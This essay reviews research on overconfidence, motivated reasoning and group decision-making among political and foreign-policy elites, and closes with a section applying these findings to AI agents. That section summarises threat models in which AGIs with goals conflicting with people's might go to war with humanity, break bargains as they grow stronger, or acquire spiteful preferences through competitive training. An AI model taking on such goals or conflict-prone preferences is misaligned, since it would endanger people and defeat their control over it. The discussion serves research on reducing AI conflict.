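Intelligence agencies have long resisted giving numerical probabilities, partly for fear that false precision would mislead decision makers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this concern in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, using survey experiments with national security professionals. Compared with officials who received verbal estimates, those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering more information. But when officials estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor at the task.

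Giving estimates in words instead of numbers doesn't remove overconfidence. In Friedman's later study, some officials answered with standard intelligence terms, and 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. A leader who wants to use numbers safely should probably get them from people whose past estimates have been scored for accuracy.

### Knowing more and updating better

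An official can be well informed and still respond badly to new information. Responding well means changing a belief by as much as the evidence warrants, which may not be much. Suppose a minister is 80 percent sure that a policy works, then reads a report that would be twice as likely to appear if the policy didn't work. Her odds should fall from 4:1 to 2:1, which means she should now be 67 percent sure. An expert who had good reason to be 95 percent sure should still be about 90 percent sure after reading the same report. An observer might call him stubborn, even though both he and the minister responded correctly.

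Motivated reasoning means bending evidence towards what one already believes. To detect it, researchers need a task where prior beliefs shouldn't affect the answer. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret performance information that had a correct reading. The politicians were more likely to misread it when it conflicted with their existing attitudes. The researchers expected more evidence to weaken the influence of those attitudes, but the influence grew stronger.

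Ordinary people make this error too, but Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information*, found that politicians were harder to correct. When politicians had to justify their evaluations, they relied more on their prior attitudes and less on the information, perhaps because they get a lot of practice defending positions. This finding also complicates the idea that accountability explains the Canadian analysts' accuracy. Analysts have to satisfy sceptical managers who want to know what will happen, whereas politicians often have to justify views they have already expressed in public.

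Expertise can make politicians more dismissive of people who disagree with them. In 2019, researchers asked 1,669 Swedish elected officials which of five policy areas they knew best and which they knew least. Each official then read a fictional appeal from a group of voters who disagreed with them about a proposal in one of those two areas, chosen at random.

When the appeal fell in their own area of expertise, officials were less likely to think that the voters understood the issue or had based their view on facts. These ratings were about a third of a point lower on a seven-point scale, or 10 to 13 percent of the average rating. Officials were also slightly less willing to accept that most voters might share the opposing view. The pattern was clearest among officials with a university degree, and years in office made no clear difference.

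The researchers called this the expertise paradox, because a parliament needs experts, but expertise may make them worse at listening. The effect may not be a bias, though, since someone who knows a lot about hospitals may be right that most people underestimate how complicated they are. In a second experiment, reminding officials of a time when their expertise had been useful made them a little less likely to admit doubts about their own decisions, but this result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The reminder did not make them measurably more dogmatic. The effect could still matter in practice, because 53 percent of Swedish members of parliament said they had a very good chance of influencing their party's position in their own area of expertise, compared with 9 percent outside it.

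Intelligence analysts seem less prone to defending a favourite theory. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* cites experiments that found little sign that British analysts favoured evidence for what they already believed. But even keen forecasters can be slow to change their minds. In the Good Judgment Project, underreacting to news caused more error than overreacting.

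### Misreading the public

Leaders also misjudge their own voters. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared seven surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites with surveys of 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. In a paired experiment, they underestimated how much the public would respond to cues from international organisations, and misjudged public opinion by more than the public itself did.

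In domestic politics, elites usually make a different mistake and assume that voters agree with them. Kertzer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which a person's estimate of a group's opinion is *D* × *E* + (1 − *D*) × *S*. *E* is the person's own opinion, *S* is their stereotype of the group, and *D* is how similar they think the group is to them, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a diplomat's support for an active foreign policy is 90 out of 100, his stereotype of the public's support is 40, and the true figure is 65. If he thinks the public is very unlike him and *D* is 0.2, he will estimate its support at 50, which is too low. If *D* is 0.8, he will estimate it at 80, which is too high. He could make either error without lacking information, since opinion polls are easy to find.

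A leader who underestimates his voters' support for involvement abroad might concede more than he needs to because he thinks they won't back a long conflict. Unlike overconfidence about winning, this error could make war less likely in a particular dispute.

### Why overconfidence matters most for bargaining

When each side is overconfident about winning, the bargaining range can only shrink, whereas loss aversion and a concern for fairness can either narrow or widen it.

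Friedman's results suggest how overconfidence could turn small disagreements into large ones. Suppose that A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and that war would cost each side 10. A's evidence justifies a 57 percent chance that A would win, and B's evidence justifies a 55 percent chance that B would win. These estimates conflict, but the two sides can still make a deal because A would accept 47 and B would concede up to 55. Now suppose that both leaders are as overconfident as the officials in the survey, who were right 57 percent of the time when they were 90 percent sure and 55 percent of the time when they were 80 percent sure. A would put its chance at 90 percent and demand at least 80, while B would put its own chance at 80 percent and concede no more than 30, so they could not make a deal.

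The tendency to believe whichever statement one is considering could cause trouble even when both sides have the same evidence. Suppose each government in an evenly matched dispute asks only whether it would win, and their answers add up to 110 percent. The range of settlements that both prefer to war then shrinks from 40–60 percent of what is in dispute to 45–55. If each side's expected losses from war are below 5 percent, the range disappears. This assumes that officials judge their prospects in war as they judged statements about other countries. Their judgments might be less accurate because they want to win, or more accurate because they would take more care.

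Overconfidence can lead to war when each side is too sure of its own success. If the leaders of A and B were both 90 percent sure that A would win, when the evidence justified only 57 percent, they could still agree on a settlement, though B would give up far more than it should. Calibration surveys don't directly measure whether people are too sure of their own success, because respondents usually have no stake in which answer is true.

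## How different are elites from the public when the experiments are pooled?

In some experiments elites were slightly less prone to a bias than students, and in others slightly more, partly because so few officials took part in each one. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) pools 162 treatment effects from 48 paired experiments in 26 studies. The elites were current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and similar people. The comparison groups were members of the public or convenience samples, such as students.

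Elites and ordinary people mostly responded alike. In their re-analysis, Guntermann and Lenz found that the treatment effect differed significantly between the two groups in 39 of the 162 cases, or 24 percent. Some of those differences will be due to chance, since 162 tests at the usual 5 percent level would produce about eight significant differences even if the groups always responded alike.

Kertzer corrected for chance findings across the 162 comparisons with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false positives among the differences it counts. It ranks the tests by p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the groups really responded alike. The smallest p-value is compared with 0.05/162, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/162, and so on. Every result up to the last one at or below its threshold counts as a difference. Nineteen of the 162 results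 counted (11.7 percent), which puts the cut-off at about 0.006. The treatment pushed elites and ordinary people in opposite directions in only 3 of the 162 (1.9 percent).

### Different people, similar responses

The comparison can be written as a regression, an equation that predicts a group's average answer:

answer = *a* + *b* × *T* + *c* × *E* + *d* × *T* × *E*

*T* is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for the rest, and *E* is 1 for elites and 0 for ordinary people. The average answer of untreated ordinary people is *a*, the treatment effect on ordinary people is *b*, and the difference between untreated elites and untreated ordinary people is *c*. The treatment effect on elites differs from the effect on ordinary people by *d*. Kertzer's 19 differences are cases where *d* was clearly not zero.

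In the Asian disease problem, 36 percent of citizens chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and describing them as deaths raised that share by 35 points. Legislators were 5 points more likely than citizens to gamble when they read about lives saved, and the change of wording moved them 4 points more than it moved citizens.

Elites can have quite different traits from the public and still have a *d* close to zero. A trait affects *d* only if it is more common in one group and also changes how people respond to the treatment. If half of officials and a quarter of voters are army veterans, and a change of wording moves veterans by 10 points and everyone else by 20, it will move officials by 15 points on average and voters by 17.5, a difference of only 2.5 points. Other traits may have the opposite effect and shrink even that difference. Kertzer's result is therefore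 compatible with the evidence that elites are more patient and more strategic than students.

### Nobody is randomly assigned to high office

Each half of a paired experiment is a proper experiment, because researchers assign the treatment at random. But they can't randomly assign people to be ministers, so comparing the two halves only compares two kinds of people. Elites tend to be older, richer and better educated than the public, and more of them are men. They also often take part under different conditions. In the disease problem, for example, the legislators met an interviewer, while the citizens answered online.

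So if elites show less of a bias than the public, or just as much, any of these things could be the reason. For example, experience might weaken a bias by 8 points while something else about officials strengthens it by 8, and the experiment would show no gap.

Researchers can add age, sex and other traits to the regression and let each one change the treatment effect. This works only for traits they have measured, and it works badly when the groups barely overlap, as with senior diplomats and undergraduates. Whether to adjust depends on the question. The unadjusted comparison between politicians and the public is more useful for predicting how a cabinet will react, since real cabinets also consist of older, educated people. Researchers who want to know how political experience changes a person need the adjusted comparison.

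Kertzer compared opinions on foreign policy in twelve waves of surveys from 1975 to 2018, which covered 5,741 American foreign policy elites and 20,479 members of the public. He checked whether policies popular with one group were also popular with the other. Without adjustment, the correlation ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for demographic differences between the groups, it ranged from 0.76 in 1998 to 0.90 in 1986.

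Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one group's opinions that the other group's opinions account for. The adjustment raised that share from 64 to 81 percent in 1986, removing almost half of the unexplained variation, and from 14 to at least 58 percent in 2016, removing at least half. By this measure, roughly half of the gap in opinions, and possibly more in 2016, came from elites being a different mix of people. But a correlation doesn't capture a gap that is the same size on every policy. If support for every policy were 20 points higher among elites than among the public, the correlation would still be perfect.

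Kertzer's abstract attributes many of the gaps in attitudes to "basic compositional differences" rather than expertise. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), a blog post about the paper, took this to mean that elites argue from the biases of their class and demographic group, which lowers the value of their expertise. That goes further than the evidence, because Kertzer's surveys can help explain where elite opinions come from but can't show whether they are right. An opinion can be common among older, wealthier men and still be well founded, and the post acknowledges that a bias can be a good thing.

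Guntermann and Lenz also checked how similar opinions were by comparing the answers of elites and ordinary people who had received no treatment in the experiments, which covered both domestic politics and foreign policy. The correlation between the two groups was 0.87 without any adjustment for demographics. There were exceptions, such as the military officers and students who made very different decisions in the same foreign crisis.

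### How large a gap could these experiments detect?

Showing that a treatment affects two groups differently is much harder than showing that it has an effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). In an experiment with equal numbers from each group, a treatment might move one group by 25 points and the other by 15, for an average effect of 20 points and a gap of 10. The gap is half as large as the average effect, but its standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is twice as large. The gap is therefore only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Because precision grows only with the square root of the sample size, researchers would need 4² = 16 times as many people to detect the gap as reliably as the average effect.

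The median samples in Kertzer's pool were 236 elites and 976 ordinary people. If each sample splits evenly between treatment and control, there are 118 elites and 488 ordinary people in each condition. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is close to 50–50, the standard error of the gap is

0.5 × √(2/118 + 2/488) ≈ 0.073,

or about 7.3 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap, the true gap must be 2.8 standard errors, which here is about 20 points.

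A gap of that size would be very large, since few treatments in political science move anyone by 20 points. If a treatment moved the public by 10 points and had no effect on elites, a comparison of two median-sized samples would miss the difference about seven times in ten. Under the stricter cut-off in Kertzer's correction, the comparison would miss it more than nine times in ten.

Small gaps are hard to detect mainly because the sample has so few elites. Even if researchers surveyed an unlimited number of citizens alongside the 236 elites, they could reliably detect only gaps of 18 points or more. To detect a 10-point gap at the same ratio of elites to citizens, they would need about 970 elites and 4,000 citizens.

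In *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues collected over 16,000 tests from about 2,000 articles and estimated that the median analysis has about 10 percent power, so it would detect a real effect of the expected size only about one time in ten. The 88 percent of cases in which Kertzer found no significant difference must therefore include some real differences that the experiments were too small to detect.

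### What the re-analysis found

Guntermann and Lenz read every study in the pool and dropped 23 of the 162 effects. Twelve were placebos in an experiment with newspaper opinion pieces, whose designers expected each piece to change opinions only on its own subject. Two more were placebos in a lobbying experiment. Six measured only whether people had noticed the treatment, and three measured things unrelated to politics, such as what people thought of a questionnaire.

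That left 139 effects. Many came from the same study and tested nearly the same thing, so Guntermann and Lenz combined these, giving more weight to the more precise estimates, and ended up with 90. They then looked at various subsets of the 90:

| Effects included | Number | Differ before correction | Differ after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kertzer's original set | 162 | 39 (24%) | 19 (12%) |
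| After dropping 23 | 139 | 36 (26%) | 16 (12%) |
| After combining similar effects | 90 | 32 (36%) | 21 (23%) |
| Mentioned in the study's abstract | 43 | 15 (35%) | 9 (21%) |
| Without incidental treatments | 73 | 26 (36%) | 16 (22%) |
| Tested for significance by the study's authors | 23 | 10 (43%) | 9 (39%) |
| Without established psychological biases | 66 | 27 (41%) | 20 (30%) |
| With a check that the treatment registered | 13 | 6 (46%) | 6 (46%) |
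| Elites interviewed in person | 52 | 14 (27%) | 10 (19%) |
| More than 50 elites | 69 | 27 (39%) | 18 (26%) |
| Ordinary people responded significantly | 28 | 13 (46%) | 12 (43%) |
| Elites responded significantly | 30 | 19 (63%) | 19 (63%) |

Combining similar effects nearly doubled the share of comparisons in which elites and the public differed, from 12 to 23 percent. The number of differences also rose, from 16 to 21, even though there were fewer comparisons. One would expect this if some real gaps had gone undetected in small samples. Guntermann and Lenz still think that Kertzer's main finding holds, since most of the effects did not differ and the precision-weighted average size of the gap hardly changed. However, a few very large experiments with gaps near zero largely determine that average, and the unweighted average is larger.

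They also take the row for samples of more than 50 elites as a sign that sample size doesn't matter much. That seems too generous, because an experiment with just over 50 elites is still too small to reliably detect a gap of less than around 40 points.

### Did the treatments do anything?

Only 28 of the 90 treatments had a significant effect on ordinary people, and only 30 had one on elites. If a treatment has no effect on anyone, *d* is zero, but that doesn't show how elites and the public would respond to a treatment that worked. For example, a general and a student who both skim past the same sentence will look equally unbiased. Guntermann and Lenz worry that almost all of the experiments may have failed in this way. People often pay little attention to surveys, and the researchers checked in only 13 cases whether the treatment had registered.

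When Guntermann and Lenz kept only the treatments that had significant effects, differences between elites and the public were much more common. The two groups differed in 12 of the 28 treatments that moved the public and 19 of the 30 that moved elites. Selecting significant effects exaggerates the gaps, so these counts don't show that elites and the public usually respond differently when a treatment has an effect.

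To see why, suppose a treatment moves both groups by 10 points. With 118 elites in each condition, the estimated effect on elites has to be about 13 points to be significant. The significant estimates will therefore all be too high, averaging about 17 points. The public's estimate will still average 10, so the selected experiments will show a 7-point gap that doesn't exist. The distortion is worse when power is lower. Gelman shows with a simulation that, at 10 percent power, significant estimates average more than three times the true effect.

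This can't account for all of the differences. If elites and the public responded alike to all 90 treatments, chance would produce only four or five significant gaps in total, and grouping the treatments afterwards couldn't add any. There were 19 just among the treatments that moved elites. So some of the differences are real, but 63 percent is probably too high an estimate of how often a working treatment affects the two groups differently. The 43 percent among treatments that moved the public is a better estimate, because the public samples are usually larger and their significant effects less inflated, but it rests on only 28 cases.

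Some of the real differences matter for politics. Guntermann and Lenz single out work by Steven Rosenzweig on candidates who support political violence. Ordinary people thought voters would reject such candidates, while elites, if anything, thought violence might help the candidates.

Guntermann and Lenz call for more experiments with treatments that demonstrably work. No later meta-analysis seems to have pooled enough of them to settle the question, but researchers have continued to compare elites with the public in individual studies. The political scientist Curtis Bram ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found all three groups about equally willing to entrench their own party's power. This adds to the evidence that elites resemble the public, but it doesn't show that they share its biases, because wanting one's party to stay in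 power is a preference, not an error.

### The classic biases

Guntermann and Lenz classed only 24 of the 90 pooled effects as tests of well-established psychological biases, and elites and ordinary people were unusually similar on these. After correction, the two groups differed on 21 of the 90 effects, and on 20 of the 66 that remained when the bias tests were excluded. By subtraction, they differed on 1 of the 24 bias tests, or 4 percent, compared with 30 percent of the other effects.

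The subtraction is approximate because the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off depends on which results are in the set. The cut-off is about 0.012 for the full 90 and about 0.015 for the 66, so a few of the 20 may have passed only because it was looser. In that case, more than one of the original 21 was a bias. The uncorrected counts can be subtracted exactly, which leaves 32 − 27 = 5 differences among the 24 bias results, so the corrected number must be between 1 and 5. Since chance alone would produce about one uncorrected difference in 24 tests, elites probably differ from other people in the strength of some biases, but these counts don't show whether they are more biased or less.

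Guntermann and Lenz's definition of the category also made this result likely. They defined it as biases already known to affect both elites and the public, and they expected few differences there. A bias that earlier researchers had seen only in students might not have qualified.

Even so, similarity between elites and the public is more informative in the standard tests of bias than in the rest of the pool, because these tests usually do change people's answers. Two groups can look alike because neither noticed the treatment, but that can't explain the similarity when a change of wording shifts both legislators and citizens by more than 30 points.

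It is also easier to test whether experienced leaders are immune to a bias than whether they are less biased than the public. If they were immune, elites would show no effect, so testing this requires only an elite sample. A sample of 236 elites would reliably reveal an effect of about 18 points, and the disease problem produced a 39-point effect among legislators. But if a wording moved the public by 35 points and officials were a third less susceptible, the gap would be about 12 points, and a comparison of median-sized samples of elites and the public would miss it nearly two times in three.

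## Do biases survive advisers, groups and real crises?

Most of the experiments described so far tested people one at a time, but a leader in a crisis usually talks to advisers before deciding. The bargaining theorist Robert Powell sees this as a basic problem for psychological explanations of war. In *Research Bets and Behavioral IR*, Powell (2017) points out that the actors in most theories of international relations are aggregates such as states, ministries and rebel factions. A bias found in individuals need not appear in what a state does.

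Powell describes two ways around the problem and thinks each has a serious drawback. Theorists can assume that a state is loss averse or overconfident, but experiments on individuals only weakly support an assumption about states. Or they can start from individual ministers and officials and work out what the group will decide. International relations scholars have long tried this, mostly without success.

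### When do errors cancel out?

Averaging advisers' estimates reduces their random errors but not any bias they share. Suppose five advisers estimate the chance of winning a war, and the evidence justifies 50 percent. If each typically misses by 15 points in a random direction, their average will typically miss by 15/√5, or about 7 points. But if all five are also biased 10 points toward optimism, their average will be too, and consulting more people like them won't help.

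Voting can enlarge a bias. In the disease problem, changing the wording raised the share of legislators who chose the gamble from 41 to 80 percent. If five such legislators took a majority vote without discussing the problem, they would choose the gamble about 33 percent of the time with the first wording and 94 percent with the second. The effect of the wording would grow from 39 percentage points to 61.

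A majority vote can also shrink the effect of a bias when few people favour an option to begin with. If a bias raises individual support for an attack from 5 to 30 percent, the chance that a majority of five people will support it rises from almost zero to only 16 percent.

Real groups talk before they decide, which might expose mistakes or reinforce them. Psychologists have found that groups often end up with a more extreme version of the view their members already leaned towards, partly because most of the arguments they hear support that view.

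### The group experiments

In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large experiments on how group discussion affects biases that Kahneman and Renshon had linked to hawkish choices. They studied three biases: reactive devaluation (discounting a proposal because an adversary made it), the intentionality bias (readily assuming that other people meant the harm they caused), and the tendency to take risks to avoid losses.

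The researchers compared individuals with hierarchical groups, in which one member outranks the others, and with horizontal groups of equals. Groups were just as susceptible as individuals to all three biases, and neither structure significantly reduced them. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to disagree.

This is good evidence against the idea that discussion reliably removes a bias. It is weaker evidence that groups and individuals are equally biased, because each group produces only one decision, so a modest reduction could go undetected. The participants were also not leaders. Officials show similar biases when tested individually, so a group of officials would probably show them too, but a real cabinet differs in having staff, intelligence reports and years of working together.

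In *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette that Vladimir Putin might take more military risks because the invasion of Ukraine had gone worse than he expected. Kertzer thought group deliberation was unlikely to restrain Putin. His view is a reasonable extrapolation from the experiment on losses, but the experiment didn't test it.

Groups may also be slow to learn from an opponent's behaviour. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes asked individuals and groups to judge an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to fight. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less when new information arrived. High estimates could help to keep the peace by encouraging concessions. The reluctance to update is more worrying, because a state gains little from a risky signal, such as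 mobilising its army, if the other side's committee is unlikely to revise its estimate.

Groups can improve some judgments, as the Good Judgment Project's teams did, but those forecasters received scores for their predictions. A cabinet in a crisis gets no scores before it decides and may have only hours to talk. People seem more likely to make hawkish choices in haste. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer report that intuitive judgment favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment with time pressure and an analysis of texts from American foreign policy elites during the Cold War.

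### Can experienced advisers make up for an inexperienced leader?

American voters often elect presidents who know little about foreign policy, and those presidents promise to appoint people who know a lot. Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, argues that this doesn't work. Her subject is the gap between how risky a policy is and how well leaders assess and reduce that risk. She thinks an inexperienced leader widens the gap in three ways:

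- **Weak monitoring.** A leader who knows the subject can spot what a briefing leaves out, and advisers who expect hard questions check their own work first. A novice is more like a patient who hears a detailed account of an operation but still can't judge the surgeon.
- **Too much delegation.** Advisers know that a novice can't easily overrule them on matters of detail. This makes them more powerful and probably more overconfident, and they may investigate only the part of the problem that interests them.
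- **Less dissent.** A public disagreement with a famous adviser is embarrassing for a leader with no reputation of his own, so he has a reason to sideline dissenters. Advisers may also make their plans sound more certain than they are, because they expect a novice to want clear answers.

Saunders gives each combination of leader and advisers its own kind of risk:

| | Experienced advisers | Less experienced advisers |
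|---|---|---|
| Experienced leader | Controlled risk (George H. W. Bush, Eisenhower) | Centralised risk (Franklin Roosevelt, Kennedy) |
| Inexperienced leader | Excess risk (George W. Bush, Truman in 1945) | Incompetent risk (in a mild form, Carter) |

Her main test compares America's two wars against Iraq. The elder Bush had been ambassador to the United Nations, envoy to China, director of the CIA and vice president. His son had almost no experience of foreign policy. Several of the same people advised both men, including Dick Cheney and Colin Powell, so the advisers' biases can't easily explain why the two administrations acted so differently.

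In October 1990 the elder Bush asked for a briefing on an attack to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Cheney, then defense secretary, and Colin Powell first reviewed the military's plan and judged parts of it unwise. Cheney concluded that attacking with the forces then in place would be very risky, and thought the president needed to understand this. Bush and his national security adviser asked many questions of their own and came to a similar view. After expelling the Iraqi army from Kuwait the following year, Bush decided, with Cheney's support, not to march on Baghdad, partly because he feared a long occupation.

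Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, George W. Bush's administration planned to overthrow Saddam Hussein with a small force and gave little thought to what would follow. About two weeks before the war, a Pentagon official briefed Bush, who said little, on postwar plans. The next day Bush asked the commanding general who would run the country. The general replied that there would be "lord mayors" in the main cities and towns, and hardly anyone pursued the matter. Colin Powell, the best-known sceptic in the cabinet, had little influence beyond persuading Bush to go to the United Nations, where Bush had him present the case for war.

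The comparison makes Saunders's argument plausible, but much else had changed by 2003. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made American officials more afraid of doing nothing. The aims also differed, since driving an army out of Kuwait didn't require a plan for governing Iraq. Saunders acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect and that hawkish preferences are hard to separate from biases such as overconfidence. Officials may also have avoided studying the occupation because an honest estimate of its cost would have weakened the case for war. She considers this explanation incomplete, partly because such a secretive administration could have expected to keep its plans hidden.

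Her evidence comes largely from journalists and from participants with reputations to protect. Colin Powell, for example, believed that Cheney's ideas had changed little since 1991 but that nobody in the new White House could contain him. Powell's view supports her theory, but he had lost the argument and may not be an impartial source.

Saunders adds that the younger Bush became more willing to question and overrule his advisers, and did so when he sent more troops to Iraq in 2007. This fits her claim about experience, but the war was going badly by then, which would have given even a newcomer reason to question the advice.

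### North Korea in 2002 and 2006

Hafner-Burton and colleagues make a similar comparison within George W. Bush's presidency. In 2002, his administration confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret uranium programme and cut off the fuel oil it received under a 1994 agreement. North Korea expelled international inspectors, threatened to restart a reactor that could supply plutonium for bombs, and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Experts on the country had thought such a response likely and were puzzled that the administration hadn't foreseen it or prepared a next move.

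In October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, arguably a graver threat, but the administration responded more mildly. It revived talks among six countries, helped resolve a dispute over frozen North Korean funds, and in 2007 reached two agreements that exchanged concessions for steps towards dismantling the country's nuclear facilities.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues attribute the change to experience. In 2002, they argue, officials saw only losses in dealing with North Korea, gambled on confrontation and failed to think several moves ahead. By 2006 the same officials had been through one crisis and could manage risk more evenly. The claim about risk is the weakest part of this explanation. It depends on experience reducing loss aversion, but in one of the main experiments on the subject, professional traders showed more loss aversion than students.

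The coding of experience also makes this a weak test of the theory. Hafner-Burton and colleagues classed four of six leading officials as novices in 2002 and two as mixed. They counted the five who were still in government in 2006 as experienced because they had lived through the 2002 crisis. "Experienced" therefore means little more than "still in office four years later", and anything else that changed in those years would explain the pattern equally well.

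A good deal did change. America was fighting a difficult war in Iraq, and many observers attributed the softer policy to "Iraq fatigue". Hafner-Burton and colleagues reply that fatigue might explain less aggression but doesn't explain more negotiation. That seems hasty, since a government that can't take on another confrontation has an obvious reason to negotiate. Control of the policy had also moved to the State Department and to diplomats who specialised in such crises. Confrontation had already failed once, so even an unbiased government might have tried something else.

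Some of the evidence even suggests the opposite. John Bolton, who had paid more attention to North Korea than any other senior official, was among those who wanted a harder line in 2002. Hafner-Burton and colleagues suggest that his experience may have made him overconfident, but if experience can explain both caution and aggression, almost any outcome will fit the theory. They call the case "suggestive rather than definitive" and note that it relies heavily on memoirs. They also acknowledge that the 2006 approach ultimately failed, so a milder policy doesn't prove better judgment.

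The two studies classify some of the same people differently. Saunders treats Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Colin Powell as veterans before the 2003 war, while Hafner-Burton and colleagues class both as novices in the North Korean crisis a few months earlier. Both labels are defensible, because expertise transfers poorly between subjects. But a researcher who already knows how a crisis ended has a lot of freedom to decide which kind of experience counted.

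### Evidence from thousands of meetings

*Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of small numbers by drawing on records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The researchers used a statistical model trained on surveys of foreign policy elites to estimate, from biographical details, how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was. The estimates therefore didn't depend on what a person said in the meetings.

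The meetings seem to have involved real debate. In a sample that a research assistant read closely, about a third of presidents' remarks asked for information or advice, and participants disagreed with one another in 64 percent of meetings. Advisers' recommendations also reflected their dispositions. Those at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 percent more likely to recommend conflict than those at the 20th.

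The researchers then classed 950 decisions about adversaries as either conflictual (702), which ranged from threats to the use of force, or cooperative (248). Presidents made more conflictual decisions when more hawkish advisers took part, even in comparisons of meetings held under the same president.

This partly answers Powell, because it suggests that individual traits do affect what a state does. The main doubt is that a president who already intends to use force may invite more generals, in which case the meeting would look hawkish because of the decision. The researchers adjusted for this selection in several ways, but they couldn't assign advisers to meetings at random.

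Hawkishness also isn't a bias. A hawk who warns of an attack may be right, and a president who listens to him may be using the evidence well. The meetings show that advisers' outlooks affect policy, which makes it more plausible that their errors do too, but the meetings don't measure those errors.

### Leaders' lives and the wars they start

Other researchers have looked for patterns in leaders' biographies. *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), by Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis, draws on the backgrounds of more than 2,000 heads of state who governed between 1875 and 2004. Former rebels and leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were among the most likely to start armed disputes. Horowitz, Stam and Rose McDermott (2005) found that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate disputes, though the pattern reversed in dictatorships dominated by one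 person.

These patterns count against the view that experience simply makes leaders more cautious, but they don't show why the leaders differ. A leader who served in the military but never fought may underestimate the horrors of war, which would be an error, or may find force more acceptable. Political systems also select leaders differently, and some authoritarian regimes may favour risk-takers.

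Time in office is just as hard to interpret. Christopher Gelpi and Joseph Grieco (2001) found that leaders with longer tenure were less likely to be targets of military challenges. An adversary who expects a newcomer to give in has a reason to test him, so a new leader may face more crises even if his judgment is excellent.

To show that a leader was biased, a researcher needs to know what the leader believed and what his evidence justified. The outcome alone is weak evidence of bias. Suppose a leader thinks he has a 70 percent chance of winning a war, and it is equally likely that he is well calibrated or that he is overconfident and his true chance is 50 percent. If he loses, the probability that he was overconfident rises only from 50 to about 63 percent, because a calibrated leader would lose 30 percent of such wars and an overconfident one would lose 50 percent. Few leaders fight enough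 wars for such evidence to add up, and few write down their odds beforehand.

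## Why would findings about elites apply to AI agents, and where does the comparison fail?

AI agents should be easier to study than presidents. A researcher can test whether an agent is overconfident without waiting for real wars, by putting it through the same crisis a thousand times and asking for its odds before each decision. But some of the fullest accounts of conflict involving AI assume, without such tests, that the AI systems will be more or less rational.

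### Rational machines that still fight

Goldstein writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. He considers systems that reason strategically, have goals that conflict with people's, and are roughly as powerful as people. He assumes that both sides will mostly act rationally, but argues that they could still go to war. Nobody has fought such a war and AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the two sides could easily disagree about their odds of winning. People also couldn't trust an AI to keep a bargain if it was about to become much stronger. A war might escalate because the two sides would lack shared limits. For example, they couldn't agree to spare each other's cities if the AIs had none.

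Goldstein doesn't hold strictly to his assumption. He expects people to be overconfident, because anyone who thinks AI systems will always be docile will put humanity's chance of victory at 100 percent. He also expects people and AIs to analyse information differently, whereas Harsanyi held that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* models AGIs as maximizers of expected utility (the essay is part of a 2022 series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*). For each option, such an agent multiplies the value it places on each possible outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes this ideal as the closest thing AI has had to a theoretical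 foundation.

Clifton's definition of rationality requires an agent to maximize expected utility according to its own probabilities, but it doesn't require those probabilities to fit the evidence. A system that is 90 percent sure of winning when its evidence justifies only 57 percent still meets the definition if it acts consistently on its 90 percent estimate. An AGI could therefore be rational in Clifton's sense and still be badly overconfident.

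Clifton adds miscoordination to Fearon's two main causes of war, private information and commitment problems. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, and each commits itself to demanding 60 because it expects the other to settle for 40. They will fight, even though each may have made a reasonable guess. AGIs might have remedies that states lack, such as letting a rival inspect copies of them or jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But Clifton gives three reasons they might still fight: becoming more transparent may take time that a rival could exploit, early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can use these remedies, and an agent's willingness to fight may be too complicated for anyone to verify.

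AGIs might also have what Clifton calls conflict-prone preferences, such as spite. In the usual example, two sides dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war costs each side 10. Both prefer any settlement that gives each side between 40 and 60 to war. If each side also subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own, war is worth 40 − 20 = 20 to each, and a settlement has to give a side about 47 to be worth as much. The bargaining range shrinks to 47–53, and a small disagreement about the odds is enough to eliminate it.

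Competitive training could make an AI system spiteful. Suppose the system can either tie its opponent at 10 points each or score 8 while its opponent scores 3. If developers reward it for its own score, it will learn to take the 10, but if they reward it for its lead over the opponent, it will learn to give up two points so that the opponent gets seven fewer.

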